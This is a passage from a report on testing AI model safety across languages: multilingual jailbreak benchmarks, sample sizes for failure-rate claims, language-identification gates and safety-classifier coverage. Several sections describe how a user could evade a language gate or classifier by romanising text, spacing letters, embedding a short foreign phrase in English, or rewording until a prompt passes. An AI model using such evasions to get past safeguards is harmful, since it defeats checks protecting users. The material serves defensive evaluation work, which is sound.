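One remedy is to report the minimum beside the mean. Salamanca and colleagues did this with MultiJail, the ten-language prompt set that Zhang and colleagues also used. They compared Tiny Aya with other small open models:

| Model | Lowest safe response rate in any language | Mean safe response rate |
|---|---|---|
| Tiny Aya Global | 87.0% | 91.1% |
| Gemma3-4B | 79.9% | 88.7% |
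| Qwen3.5-4B | 53.7% | 88.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 1.6% | 85.8% |
| Ministral-3-3B | 19.5% | 66.2% |

Gemma3-4B and Qwen3.5-4B have almost the same mean, but their minimums differ by 26 percentage points, so reporting only the mean would hide a large difference between them. All these models are small and the results come from the developer of the winning one, so the results don't show how larger models behave.

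The minimum safe rate also needs interpretation. Qwen3-4B's minimum is 1.6%, for Swahili, but most of its other Swahili responses were invalid rather than harmful. Salamanca and colleagues classified 91% as invalid and 7% as unsafe. Ministral-3-3B's Swahili responses were 44% invalid and 37% unsafe, which is more dangerous despite the higher safe rate. In each of the other nine languages, Qwen3-4B had a higher safe rate than Tiny Aya Global. A deployer who could reliably keep Swahili out might therefore prefer Qwen3-4B, but one who serves customers in Kenya would not. The safety case should include the full table because neither the mean nor the minimum alone would lead to the right choice.

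A safety claim should also separate refusals from responses that are harmless only because the model failed to understand. In Cohere Labs' *Mix, Fine-Tune, Break*, a volunteer team used recent news stories in seven harm categories to generate harmful prompts that mixed English with Hindi or Romanian, which native and near-native speakers then checked. A benchmark with only two labels, safe and unsafe, would have rated Tiny Aya Global 96% safe on these prompts, but the model refused only 66% of them. In about 30% of cases it was confused, for example answering in the wrong language or treating the request as a translation exercise.

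These are interim results for two language pairs. The team doesn't count the confused responses as unsafe, but it worries that a better model will understand the prompts, and nobody knows whether it will then refuse or comply. If the parcel company counts confusion as safety in its scope statement, a model upgrade could make the claim false.

An automated judge may also be reliable in only some languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) describes a joint exercise, led by Singapore's AI Safety Institute, that tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2 in ten languages and five harm categories. A language model judged the answers, and people then checked its judgements. According to the Frontier Model Forum, the automated judge differed materially from human experts in several languages, most of all in Japanese and Telugu. The Forum advises developers to validate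 such a judge separately for each language and cultural context before relying on it. If the parcel company has checked its judge only on English answers, its Hindi failure rate is uncertain because the judge may misgrade Hindi answers.

### How many prompts each entry needs

Separate results require more tests. Suppose testers draw n independent prompts from the kind of request the claim covers and the assistant fails on none of them. If its true failure rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes this probability equal to 0.05:

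p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

300 prompts without a failure support the claim that the assistant fails on at most about 1% of such requests, but not the claim that it never fails. Lowering that bound to 0.1% would require about 3,000 prompts without a failure.

A company that wants the 1% bound for each of 16 policy areas in each of 12 languages therefore needs 12 × 16 × 300 = 57,600 prompts, or 115,200 if it tests images as well as typed text. These totals are enough only if the assistant passes every prompt. If it fails once in a language and policy area, the company needs 473 prompts there for the same bound, and two failures raise that to 628.

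Each bound also has a 5% chance of being wrong. If the true failure rate were exactly 1% in all 192 combinations, about ten would pass by luck on average. To have 95% confidence in all 192 bounds at once, a cautious tester would divide the 5% error allowance among them, which raises the requirement to 822 prompts per combination and nearly 158,000 in total.

Collecting several answers to the same prompt, or lightly rewording it, doesn't reduce these numbers because neither adds independent prompts. The calculation also applies only to requests like those in the sample. An attacker who searches for a prompt that works is not drawing at random, so the 1% bound doesn't estimate how often a determined attacker will succeed.

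Published test sets are generally smaller than this. MultiJail has 315 prompts per language, just enough for a bound near 1% on a whole language if a model passed them all, and none of the models in the table came close. Anthropic used 6,000 handwritten prompts for the baseline tests of Opus 4.6, covering 15 topics and both harmful and benign requests. Even if it ran all 6,000 in each language and split them evenly, each topic would have only 200 harmful prompts per language. If the 6,000 were the total for all seven languages, each topic would have about 29 per language. Either number is enough to detect a large regression but too small to support a 1% claim about a single topic in a single language.

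The company can test fewer prompts if it claims less. With 300 prompts per language, spread over the 16 policy areas, it needs 3,600 prompts for 12 languages. This supports a claim about harmful requests in Hindi overall, weighted by the test's mix of topics, but not a claim about Hindi requests involving weapons, where the gaps that Zhang and colleagues found would matter most.

### Tiers of coverage

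No company will test thousands of languages at full depth, and the Frontier Model Forum proposes dividing them into three tiers. The first would have full evaluation capability for high-priority languages, which developers would choose by number of speakers, presence of threat actors, variety of language families and scripts, and available resources. The second would have basic capability for additional languages. The third would set a safety floor for low-resource languages and direct research investment towards them. Tests of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards, should cover more languages than ordinary use would justify.

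The Forum does not say how many prompts each tier needs or what failure rate would satisfy the safety floor. A safety case has to supply both, and can use the sample-size arithmetic to do so. Suppose the parcel company places three of its 12 languages in the first tier, with 300 prompts per language in each of 16 policy areas, and the other nine in the second tier, with 300 prompts per language in total. This takes 14,400 + 2,700 = 17,100 prompts, less than a third of the full programme. The company must then make a weaker claim about the nine, and a statement that simply lists all 12 as "tested" would mislead the reviewer.

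The Forum's advice on reporting guards against this. The Forum recommends reporting results separately by language, by dialect or script where relevant, by harm category and by the method testers used to elicit the response, along with the disagreement between raters. It also recommends testing the underlying model and the finished product separately, since a failure in Hindi may come from the model, from a classifier around it or from both. It prefers prompts written by native speakers to translations from English, which can miss harms that have no English equivalent.

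The brief concerns weapons and cyberattacks, where some details must stay confidential, and it calls for disclosure rules that keep the test items private while making methods and aggregate results public. A parcel company has less to keep confidential, so it could publish its whole table of results and withhold only the prompts, to prevent anyone from training a model to pass them.

### A sample scope statement

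Suppose the parcel company has now tested Swahili and Hindi as well as English. Its scope statement might read as follows, with invented figures for everything except the original English test:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | Website assistant, release 3.2, with system prompt 14 and no separate safety classifier |
| Claim | The assistant complies with no more than 2.5% of harmful requests of the kinds tested, in each language, mixture and channel listed |
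| Languages and scripts | English (en-GB, en-US); Swahili (sw-KE, sw-TZ); Hindi in Devanagari (hi-Deva) |
| Spelling | Standard spelling and ordinary typing errors; Hindi in Latin letters (hi-Latn) excluded |
| Mixtures | English with Swahili, either language dominant, code-mixing index 10 to 50, harmful part in either language; all others excluded |
| Encoding | Unicode text after normalisation; words that mix scripts and coded text such as Base64 excluded |
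| Channels | Text typed in the chat box; English delivery notes from the tracking tool; images, speech and uploaded files excluded |
| Replies | In the customer's language, or in English if the message is mixed |
| Evidence: English | 1,000 prompts, 10 failures, upper bound 1.7% |
| Evidence: Swahili | 600 prompts, 3 failures, upper bound 1.3% |
| Evidence: Hindi | 300 prompts, no failures, upper bound 1.0% |
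| Evidence: English–Swahili | 300 prompts, 2 failures, upper bound 2.1% |
| Evidence: delivery notes | 300 hostile notes, 1 failure, upper bound 1.6% |
| Grading | Automated judge, checked by two speakers of each language on 100 answers; confused answers reported separately |
| Anything not listed | Outside the declared scope |

Each upper bound has 95% confidence, and even the weakest result meets the claim's limit. The company should set that limit before testing so that it can't choose a number to fit the results.

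The claim has an entry for replies because a customer can write in a tested language and receive an answer in an untested one. Anthropic tells developers that Claude infers the response language from the conversation, and advises them to state the language in the system prompt for production use. The company making the claim tested its system with such an instruction in system prompt 14, so changing that prompt would call the evidence into question even if the model stayed the same.

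The statement gives no separate limit on the failure rate for any single kind of harm. If the 300 Hindi prompts are spread evenly over eight kinds, each kind gets about 37, and 37 prompts without a failure are still consistent with a true failure rate of nearly 8%. A reviewer who worries about weapons in Hindi can see from the table that the company needs more prompts on that subject.

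## Can software that detects languages work as a gate?

The parcel company's scope statement lists English, Swahili, Hindi in Devanagari and English–Swahili mixtures, and excludes everything else. To enforce it on typed messages, the company needs software that can tell an excluded language, such as Tagalog, from English before the assistant replies. Free language identifiers cover up to about 2,000 languages and are accurate on long, edited text in a single language, but customers' messages are often short, misspelt or in a mix of languages.

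### From letters to a label

Many identifiers, including GlotLID, with more than 2,000 labels, and OpenLID, with about 200, use an open-source text classifier called fastText. Radoła, Crego and Yvon (2026), in *Improving Language Identification for Code-Switched Utterances with Integer Linear Programming*, set out its calculation. A gate built on it would work as follows:

1. The software splits the message into words, and each word into short overlapping character sequences. "Parcel" contains "pa", "arc", "rcel" and so on.
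2. Training has given each sequence a vector, which is a list of numbers. The software adds up the vectors in each word, plus one for the word itself if it is common, and averages the words to get a vector **e** for the message.
3. Each known language *l* also has a vector, **b**ₗ. Multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding the results gives that language's score, sₗ = **b**ₗ · **e**.
4. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1: P(l) = exp(sₗ) / Σ exp(sₖ), where the sum runs over every known language *k*.
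5. The gate passes the message if the most probable language is in the declared scope and its probability exceeds a threshold, such as 0.5.

The probabilities add up to 1 over only the languages the identifier was trained on, so a message in any other language has all its probability divided among those. Suppose the company trains an identifier on just English, Swahili and Hindi, and a Tagalog message scores 2, 1 and 0 for them. English gets a probability of 67%, and the message passes. If the identifier were also trained on Tagalog and the message scored 5 for it, Tagalog would get 93% and English less than 5%. A gate with three declared languages therefore needs an identifier trained on many more.

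Even an identifier with labels for many languages misses some. *OpenLID-v3* (Fedorova, Arefyev and colleagues, 2026) describes "trash bin" languages, whose labels collect text that fits no other label. In one large web collection the trash bin was Ligurian, a regional language of Italy. The identifier had no label for Francoprovençal, a neighbouring language, and labelled it Ligurian. It also recognised Serbian only in Cyrillic, and half of the collection's "Bosnian" was Serbian in Latin letters.

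To save memory, fastText assigns every character sequence to one of a fixed number of slots, so an unfamiliar sequence shares a slot with familiar ones (Kargaran, Yvon and Schütze, 2024, *GlotCC*). As a result, it can also label text in a script absent from its training data as a known language, sometimes with high probability.

An identifier needs a way to abstain. The threshold works for this if low probabilities accompany errors. Developers can also add labels for things that are not known languages. Kargaran and colleagues trained GlotLID on random strings from scripts for which they had no reliable text, creating 157 "undetermined" labels, and added labels for garbled files. Fedorova and colleagues added a "not-a-language" label to OpenLID, but the new version sometimes applied it to colloquial, badly punctuated sentences from Balkan parliamentary debates. A gate that blocked everything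 with that label would turn away some customers for writing informally.

### Which messages are hard to identify?

Short messages contain little evidence of which language they are in. *Are you speaking my languages?* (2026) gives the example of "ja", a word in more than ten languages. When Radoła and colleagues ran GlotLID on a sample of clean text, it gave the correct language an average probability of 0.98 for whole sentences but only 0.31 for single words. GlotLID labelled "i the same lady how u doing" as Norwegian. Retraining a similar identifier on isolated words as well as sentences raised the single-word average to 0.50.

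Names, dates and codes may not belong to any particular language. Fedorova and colleagues traced errors in Scandinavian text to items such as the name "Georg Johannes Toft" and a delivery date. Messages to a parcel company are full of names, addresses and tracking numbers, so the company should remove these before running the identifier and should not block a message that contains nothing else.

Identifiers often confuse closely related languages, which share much of their vocabulary. Fedorova and colleagues tested identifiers on the posts of 94 Twitter users who wrote Serbian in Latin letters. OpenLID-v3 recognised 31% of them as Serbian and GlotLID 24%. Some text has no single right answer. A Norwegian speaker who checked a test set for Nynorsk, one of the two written standards of Norwegian, found that 40% of its samples were also valid in the other. *CHALIS* (2026), a set of deliberately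 difficult tests, found that several identifiers assigned nearly all ambiguous sentences to the dominant language of a pair. This confusion matters for a gate only when one of the related languages is in scope and the other is not. Mistaking Bosnian for Croatian does no harm if both are excluded, but confusing Hindi with Nepali matters for the parcel company, which has declared Hindi and excluded Nepali, because the two use the same script.

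The same problem affects dialects. To reduce errors, Fedorova and colleagues merged eight Arabic dialects into one label in OpenLID-v3. A company that has tested only Egyptian Arabic cannot use the software to enforce that limit, however accurate it is, because that label is broader than the company's scope.

Romanising text removes its original script, one of the strongest clues to its language. *CHALIS* describes the effect of transliteration on all four identifiers it tested as "catastrophic". The identifiers also failed when there was a space between every letter, but they handled missing accents and look-alike characters better. A hostile user could try romanising text or spacing out its letters to get past a gate. Kargaran and colleagues trained GlotLID to label spaced-out text as noise, so a gate could at least treat text with that label as out of scope.

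### Accuracy outside clean text

Developers usually report results on professionally translated sentences. Ojo, Kamel and Adelani (2025), in *DIVERS-Bench*, ran eight identifiers on that kind of text and on four other collections. They used the F1 score, which combines precision (how many of the texts given a label really are in that language) with recall (how many texts in the language receive its label). A perfect score is 100. The table gives results for four of the identifiers:

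| Identifier | Formal translations (FLORES) | Children's stories | Sentences for reading aloud | Tweets | Translations into less-resourced languages (SMOL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlotLID | 93.3 | 90.3 | 69.3 | 71.8 | 64.6 |
| ConLID | 94.1 | 87.2 | 84.3 | 59.2 | 61.6 |
| OpenLID | 86.8 | 70.5 | 71.3 | 67.2 | 46.1 |
| LangID | 30.0 | 50.7 | 69.3 | 77.4 | 9.9 |

Some of these drops occur because the systems don't support every language tested. When Ojo and colleagues counted only the languages each system supports, GlotLID's score on SMOL rose from 64.6 to 87.1. Its score on tweets stayed at 71.8, so the difficulty there is how tweets are written. LangID, an older tool that supports 97 languages, scored highest on the tweets, which were in only eight languages. The parcel company should compare identifiers on its own customers' messages, because the one that scores highest on a broad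 benchmark may not be the best choice.

*CommonLID* (Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues, 2026) found a similar drop on ordinary web pages. Native speakers labelled 373,230 lines of text in 109 language varieties. On supported languages alone, GlotLID scored 96.5 on FLORES+, an updated version of the formal translations, but 68.6 on the web text. The researchers used existing identifiers to find pages to label, so text those identifiers could not recognise is probably under-represented.

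A large language model is not an easy replacement for a dedicated language detector such as GlotLID. On a smaller sample drawn from six test sets, GPT-5 scored 91.8 and GlotLID 93.5 for 76 widely supported languages. For African languages, GPT-5 scored 66.6 and GlotLID 90.6. Newer models may have narrowed this gap, but Ortiz Suarez and colleagues also note that language models need far more computing power for the same task.

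### Mixed-language messages

Most language identifiers choose one label for a whole message. Ojo and colleagues tested whether the two most probable labels would identify both languages in code-mixed sentences. They used ten sets of sentences covering nine language pairs (two sets mix Arabic with English). The "full match" score is the percentage of sentences for which a system named both languages correctly. Of the 50 scores they published for five systems, 37 were below 1%. The highest was OpenLID's 16.0% on Basque and Spanish.

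The "partial match" scores are much higher, at 44 to 50, because they give credit for identifying only some of a sentence's languages. Each sentence's score is the number of languages that appear in both the prediction and the correct answer, divided by the number that appear in either. A system that names only English for an English–Tamil sentence gets 1/2, so a system that regularly names one language and misses the other would score near 50.

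Mislabeling mixed-language messages is dangerous when a gate relies on language identification. The gate is likely to let through a harmful Tagalog phrase in a mostly English message, because the identifier will label the whole message English.

Radoła and colleagues improved on an existing method, MaskLID, which finds the dominant language, removes the words that fit it, and repeats the process on what remains. MaskLID can remove too many words in the first round and leave too few to reveal another language. The researchers replaced this sequence with integer linear programming, a way of finding the best combination of yes-or-no choices under fixed rules. The program considers all the words together and assigns them to languages so as to maximise:

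(total of the word–language scores) / (number of words) − P × (number of languages used)

The penalty P makes the program less likely to add a language because of one odd word. Each word can have only one language, and each language must account for a minimum number of characters. The full version also gives less weight to the second language than to the dominant one. The word scores come from the identifier that the researchers retrained on isolated words.

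They tested the method on eight language pairs and counted a result as correct only if the predicted set of languages matched exactly. Accuracy on mixed sentences was 0.54, up from about 0.30 with GlotLID and MaskLID. Overall accuracy, including sentences in one language, rose from 0.54 to 0.71.

The balanced version still misses nearly half the mixtures and gives the wrong set of languages for 12% of the single-language sentences. The researchers' other settings show the trade-off:

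| Setting | Mixed sentences correct | Single-language sentences correct |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned for mixtures | 67% | 4% |
| Balanced | 54% | 88% |
| Tuned for single languages | 42% | 96% |

The setting tuned for mixtures almost always reports two languages, often labelling text that is only in English as English and Dutch. Under the parcel company's scope, that would block nearly every customer. Speed is a smaller obstacle. The balanced version took about 25 seconds to process 80 sentences on a desktop computer, so a million messages of similar length would take almost four such computers a full day. The method has so far been tried only on text in the Latin alphabet.

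### Spoken language

If the company later accepts voice messages, its gate will have to identify languages from sound, which carries no information about script. In *Anuvani-LID*, Fernandes and Choudhary (2026) trained a dedicated identifier on 54,643 hours of speech in 22 Indian languages and Indian English. Its average F1 score across 37 test conditions was 0.914 out of 1, against 0.863 for Gemini 3.5 Flash, a general-purpose model. On one-second clips of read speech, the scores were 0.764 and 0.520. A voice gate should therefore wait for more than a word or two before it identifies the language.

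Unlisted languages were harder to reject when they resembled listed ones. The researchers scored how well the identifier's confidence separated listed languages from other audio, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. The score was 0.84 for Chhattisgarhi, which is closely related to Hindi, and 0.89 to 0.91 for music and for languages from outside India. The identifier also labelled 28% of clips in Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English, as Urdu and 23% as English.

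Accents cause errors even when the language is in scope. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Accent-Language Confusion in Self-Supervised Speech Representations for Language Identification*, tested an identifier from Meta that covers 4,017 languages on three collections of English spoken by non-native speakers. It recognised 93% of the clips as English in one collection, 57% in another, and only 14% in the third, which was recorded by speakers from India. It labelled most of the misidentified clips as the speaker's first language or a related one. A gate using this identifier would reject many people's English as an unsupported language.

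Kim and colleagues found a fairly simple correction. They used native speech to find the direction in the model's internal representation that separates English from the speakers' first languages, then removed that component before classification. This raised recognition of the Indian speakers' English by 51 to 71 percentage points across five versions of the model and barely changed results for native speech. They tested the correction only for English, so it may not work as well for strongly accented Swahili.

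### What the errors mean for a million messages

Suppose the company's assistant receives 1,000,000 typed messages a day and 2% of them are outside the declared scope. Suppose also that the gate passes 97% of in-scope messages and catches 90% of out-of-scope messages.

Of the 980,000 messages in scope, the gate wrongly blocks 3%, or 29,400. Of the 20,000 out of scope, it correctly blocks 18,000 and lets 2,000 through. So 62% of the 47,400 messages it blocks are in scope.

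The general formula is:

share of blocked messages that were in scope = (1 − q)f / [(1 − q)f + qc]

where q is the share of traffic outside the scope, f is the rate at which the gate blocks in-scope messages, and c is the rate at which it catches the others. With the same error rates and 10% of traffic outside the scope, the share would fall from 62% to 23%.

Researchers who collect web text know this effect well. In *Language ID in the Wild* (2020), Caswell, Breiner and colleagues trained identifiers that scored well on test sets, but for many less-resourced languages, only about 5% of the web text they collected was in the right language. *FineWeb2* (2025) reports that sometimes over 90% of the text an identifier labels as a rare language is actually in a more common related language. Fedorova and colleagues therefore recommend comparing identifiers by recall and false positive rate (the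 equivalents of c and f for a gate), which do not depend on how common each language is.

The company can move the threshold. Raising the probability that a message needs in order to pass catches more out-of-scope messages and blocks more customers who should have passed. With invented but plausible figures, the choices might be:

| In-scope messages passed | Out-of-scope messages caught | Wrongly blocked per day | Rightly blocked per day | Missed per day | Share of blocked messages that were in scope |
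|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.5% | 70% | 4,900 | 14,000 | 6,000 | 26% |
| 99% | 80% | 9,800 | 16,000 | 4,000 | 38% |
| 97% | 90% | 29,400 | 18,000 | 2,000 | 62% |
| 90% | 98% | 98,000 | 19,600 | 400 | 83% |

Raising the share of out-of-scope messages caught from 80% to 90% means wrongly blocking about ten more messages for each extra one caught, and going from 90% to 98% means wrongly blocking about 43. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how dangerous the assistant's untested answers are and on what happens to a blocked customer. The gate can be stricter if a blocked message only prompts a question than if it ends the conversation.

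The average pass rate can also hide a high block rate for one language. Suppose 95% of in-scope messages are in English and 5% are in Swahili. A gate that passes 99% of the English messages and blocks 41% of the Swahili ones would still pass 97% overall.

Using one threshold for every language makes this more likely. *FineWeb2* tested thresholds by training models on the text each one kept. The best thresholds were above 0.8 for Arabic and Russian but about 0.3 for Swahili. Those thresholds are for selecting training data, so the company shouldn't copy them, but they suggest that identifiers are less confident about Swahili. A threshold of 0.8, chosen on English messages, might exclude many of the Swahili speakers for whom the company extended its scope.

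On these figures, the gate reduces the out-of-scope share of messages reaching the assistant from 2% to about 0.2%, which is a real benefit. But the 90% catch rate applies to ordinary customers, not to an attacker who keeps rewording a request until one version passes.

### Ways to reduce the errors

Checking the script first is reliable and takes little compute, and *Are you speaking my languages?* suggests looking for unexpected scripts instead of unexpected languages. The parcel company could exclude Arabic, Cyrillic and Thai letters this way without estimating any probabilities, but it would still need an identifier for text in Latin letters. Devanagari text would need one too, since at least ten of the languages that Fernandes and Choudhary studied use that script. Kargaran and colleagues suggest also using the script to narrow the identifier's options, by ruling out languages that are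 never written in it.

Checking each sentence or phrase separately helps with mixed-language messages because a long English passage can no longer outweigh a short Tagalog one. But the language of a phrase is harder to identify than that of a whole message, and every extra check adds a chance of error. If the gate wrongly flags 3% of phrases and its errors are independent, it will flag 14% of in-scope messages with five phrases. The company could limit this by acting only on phrases above a minimum length, though an attacker could then keep the Tagalog phrase short.

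Running two identifiers lets the company choose which error to reduce. When Fedorova and colleagues accepted a label only if OpenLID-v3 and GlotLID agreed on it, both false positives and coverage fell. The two identifiers never agreed on the Balkan Twitter posts. If the company requires agreement before it passes a message, it will miss fewer out-of-scope messages but block more customers. Requiring agreement before it blocks a message has the opposite effect.

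A gate can use conversation history to identify the language of short messages. If a customer has written four long messages in English, a reply of "ok" or "ja" is probably safe to treat as part of an English conversation. The gate should use history only when the current message is ambiguous. If earlier English messages could outweigh clear evidence of Tagalog, an attacker could get a Tagalog message past the gate by writing in English first.

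The company can also ask customers which language they are using, through a menu or a question such as "Are you writing in English?" This lets an honest customer correct the gate, but a hostile customer can lie, so the answer should help decide uncertain cases and never override a confident detection. The gate then has three possible results (in scope, out of scope and unsure), and the company needs a suitable fallback for each of the last two results.

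### What evidence should a safety case contain?

A published benchmark score for the identifier is not enough, because the company has added a threshold, a declared list and perhaps several other checks. A reviewer should ask for:

- the version of the identifier, its full list of labels, the thresholds, and a table showing how each label corresponds to an entry in the declared scope;
- the share of in-scope messages wrongly blocked, for each declared language and mixture, and separately for short messages, informal spelling and, in speech, accents;
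- the share of out-of-scope messages missed, for each major excluded language, including close relatives of the declared ones, romanised text and languages that the identifier does not know;
- results on mixed messages in which the excluded language is the shorter part and contains the harmful request;
- results from testers who deliberately try to get past the gate;
- the number of messages behind each figure and the resulting upper bound.

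If the gate misses 50 of 500 Tagalog messages, for example, the observed miss rate is 10%, but the safety case should use the 95% upper bound, which is between 12% and 13%.

The test messages should come from real customers where possible, and people who speak the languages should label them. Wrongful blocks are easy to measure after launch, because on the example's figures a speaker who reads 300 blocked messages will find about 186 that were in scope. Misses are much harder to find, because only about two in every 1,000 passed messages are out of scope. A random sample of 300 passed messages would therefore be almost useless for estimating the miss rate. The company should also review the passed messages about which the identifier was least confident, and regularly send test messages in excluded languages to the gate to see how many get through.

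## Which languages do safety classifiers cover?

Even a good gate would let some Tagalog messages reach the parcel company's assistant, and a perfect one would still let through harmful requests in English. Companies often add a safety classifier to catch harmful requests that pass the gate. Classifiers also have limited language coverage, and they can cover fewer languages than the model they protect.

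### How a classifier is trained and placed

A product can run a classifier on the user's prompt before the model answers, and again on the response before the user sees it. Blocking a prompt saves the compute needed to generate an answer, while checking the response can catch a harmful answer to a prompt that looked innocent.

PolyGuard is a classifier that does both. Kumar, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *PolyGuard*, built it as follows:

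1. They took WildGuardMix, an English collection of prompts and responses, and added real conversations in many languages.
2. They used translation software to turn the English examples into 16 other languages.
3. They had language models label the kind of harm in each English example, and gave every translation the label of its original.
4. They trained a general language model further on the resulting 1.91 million examples. It now writes a short verdict on whether the request is harmful, whether the response refuses it, whether the response is harmful, and which kinds of harm are present.

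The third step assumes that a harmful sentence is still harmful in translation. To check this, the researchers asked bilingual raters to judge 50 examples in each language. The majority verdicts on originals and translations nearly always matched. The agreement score averaged 0.94, where 1 is perfect, and was lowest for Japanese, at 0.76. The raters agreed much less with one another, at 0.46, so how to define harm was more uncertain than whether translation preserved it.

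A general model can learn Swahili from ordinary Swahili text, but a classifier also needs messages labeled as harmful or harmless. Few people have written these in Swahili, and translating them from English requires good translation software. Kumar and colleagues left out low-resource languages because they lacked models good enough for the task. Classifiers also tend to be small because they must check every message. PolyGuard's versions range from 0.5 billion to 8 billion parameters.

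The safety of the largest models now varies less across languages. *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026) repeats the MultiJail test on 13 models from 2025 and 2026. For every frontier model from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, safety in low-resource and high-resource languages differed by at most one percentage point. In a product built on one of these models, the classifier may therefore have a larger language gap than the model.

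### Languages trained, tested and advertised

Saying that a classifier "covers" a language can mean that its safety training included the language, that someone tested it in that language, or only that its developer says it works there. These can differ widely, as they do for DuoGuard, a small classifier from 2025. *CREST* (Bansal and Mishra, 2025) lists it as supporting 29 languages, perhaps counting those of the general model it is built on. Kumar and colleagues note that its developers evaluated it in only four, and report that in their own tests on collections of toxic text, it caught 94% of the English examples, 9% of the Thai ones and 1% of the Ukrainian ones.

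Joshi, Paul and colleagues (2025), in *CultureGuard*, describe a classifier that Nvidia trained on nine languages and says effectively supports over 20. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a classifier for prompts only, which the company Astroware AI released in July 2026. The counts for four classifiers are:

| Classifier | Languages in safety training | Languages its developers tested | Languages advertised |
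|---|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard | 17 | 17, plus Ukrainian and combined scores for others | 17 |
| CultureGuard | 9 | 20 | Over 20 |
| CREST | 13 | 27, plus combined scores for others | 100 |
| HaloGuard 1.0 | English and 46 others | English and 16 others | 46 |

PolyGuard's coverage claim is the simplest because its developers trained and tested it in all 17 languages they advertise. HaloGuard's training data includes Swahili, Tagalog and Burmese, but the published results give no scores for them. CREST's developers tested it in many languages that its safety training didn't include. Those test results are better evidence for a safety case than training data alone.

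Nvidia's claim rests on an experiment in which Joshi and colleagues trained versions of CultureGuard on 2 to 12 languages. They tested each version on two sets of 17 languages, 20 in all. On PolyGuard's test prompts, the average F1 score rose from 70.7 with two training languages to 78.6 with four, but only to 79.0 with nine. Most of the benefit therefore came from the first few languages, and some of what the classifier learned carries over to languages it wasn't trained on.

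However, the researchers published only averages for this experiment, which could hide a very weak result in one language. If the nine-language version is the one they released, it averaged about 78.7 on the eight unfamiliar languages in PolyGuard's test, almost the same as on the familiar ones. The unfamiliar languages in the two tests were Korean, Hebrew and several European languages, so the experiment provides little evidence about performance on Swahili.

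*PL-Guard* (2025) lists eight supported languages for Meta's Llama Guard: English, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Portuguese, Spanish and Thai. Alibaba's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) uses PolyGuard's test data and RTP-LX, a set of toxic prompts, for languages other than English. Two later comparisons that include Qwen3Guard, *OpenGuardrails* (2025) and *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), give separate scores for ten languages and combine the rest under "Others", so a company that serves one of those remaining languages cannot find that language's score.

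### How much do classifiers miss?

Joshi and colleagues ran several classifiers on MultiJail in four languages. The table gives the share of harmful prompts each one missed:

| Classifier | English | Arabic | Thai | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CultureGuard | 3.9% | 10.8% | 8.9% | 7.3% |
| PolyGuard | 3.9% | 15.2% | 13.0% | 9.5% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 | 3.9% | 26.7% | 37.1% | 14.6% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3, reasoning off | 4.3% | 32.7% | 60.6% | 14.6% |
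| Llama Guard 4 | 35.9% | 49.5% | 40.6% | 39.0% |

The first three classifiers have identical English results, but in Thai one of them misses four times as many prompts as another. IBM's Granite Guardian got worse in Thai between versions while staying about the same in English and Chinese, so a company that tested only those two languages before upgrading would not have noticed the decline.

Small differences between English and the other languages are less meaningful because the English test apparently left out some prompts. The English percentages are consistent with a set of 281 prompts, and the others with a set of 315. MultiJail contains a few harmless prompts, and if the 34 missing ones are harmless, correctly passing them would add up to 10.8 points to the apparent miss rate in the other languages. This could explain all of CultureGuard's gap between English and Arabic, but not Granite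 Guardian's 60.6% in Thai.

Most papers report these results as F1 scores, which make the misses look smaller. When every test item is harmful, the classifier cannot raise a false alarm, so precision is 100% and the score depends only on recall, R:

F1 = 2R / (1 + R)

Granite Guardian 3.3 caught 39.4% of the Thai prompts, though its F1 score of 56.5 might suggest that it caught more than half.

Llama Guard 4 missed over a third of the prompts even in English, so language is not its main problem here. Classifiers differ in what they count as harmful. *OpenGuardrails* reports results on RTP-LX, a dataset that consists largely of insults and other toxic remarks. Llama Guard 4's F1 score there is 37.6 in English and 29.5 in Spanish. The Spanish score is its lowest across the ten languages, although Spanish is on Llama Guard's list. HaloGuard's developers left RTP-LX out of their evaluation because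 an insult is not a request for help with something harmful.

A classifier's weakest language can also change with the test, so a company can't identify it from a single benchmark. On RTP-LX, the largest Qwen3Guard model scored lowest in Indonesian, at 75.4, and reached 90.6 in Chinese. *YuFeng-XGuard* reports a comparison on different data, in which the same model scored lowest in Chinese, at 82.7, and reached 88.6 in Indonesian. WildGuard, an older classifier trained mainly on English, scored 17.3 in Arabic on RTP-LX and 78.0 in the other comparison.

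A classifier's performance also depends on whether it screens prompts or responses. On PolyGuard's Hindi test data, Llama Guard 4 scored 59.6 for prompts and 44.6 for responses, so a test of one doesn't support a claim about the other.

Cloud moderation services have similar gaps. In 2025, Kumar and colleagues tested three of them on MultiJail. OpenAI's service scored 82.6 in English and 66.9 across the other languages, while Google's scored 83.1 and 80.9. Perspective API, from Google's Jigsaw unit, scored 53.8 and 45.4.

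Separate collections of toxic text gave more extreme results. OpenAI's service missed 0.2% of the Portuguese examples and 58% of the Ukrainian ones. Google's missed 2% of the Portuguese, 13% of the Ukrainian and 58% of a set of Thai tweets. PolyGuard missed 54% of those tweets, even though Thai is one of its training languages. The collections differ in content as well as language, so language may not explain the whole difference. But PolyGuard's Thai result is a reason to be wary of classifiers that learned a language mostly from translations. The services may have changed since 2025, so a company should record the date of its own test.

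### CREST's language groups

Bansal and Mishra wanted to cover 100 languages without translating the training data into all of them. They used XLM-R, a model already trained on text in 100 languages, which represents each sentence as a list of numbers. Sentences in related languages tend to get similar lists.

The researchers translated MultiJail into all 100 languages and averaged the lists for each language, which gave every language a single position. They then used the k-means algorithm to sort the languages into eight groups, keeping each language as close as possible to the centre of its group. They chose one or two languages with plenty of digital text from each group, 13 in all, and trained CREST on an English safety dataset translated into those languages.

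The groups partly follow language families and regions, and one contains Hindi and 14 other languages, mostly from South Asia. To check that training carries over within a group, the researchers trained classifiers on one language each and tested them on all 15. The Hindi classifier had an average F1 score of 85.6, and the Sindhi classifier 78.0. On Sindhi, the Hindi classifier scored 86.1, slightly higher than the Sindhi classifier. If these results are right, training on a well-resourced language can matter more than training on the language users write in.

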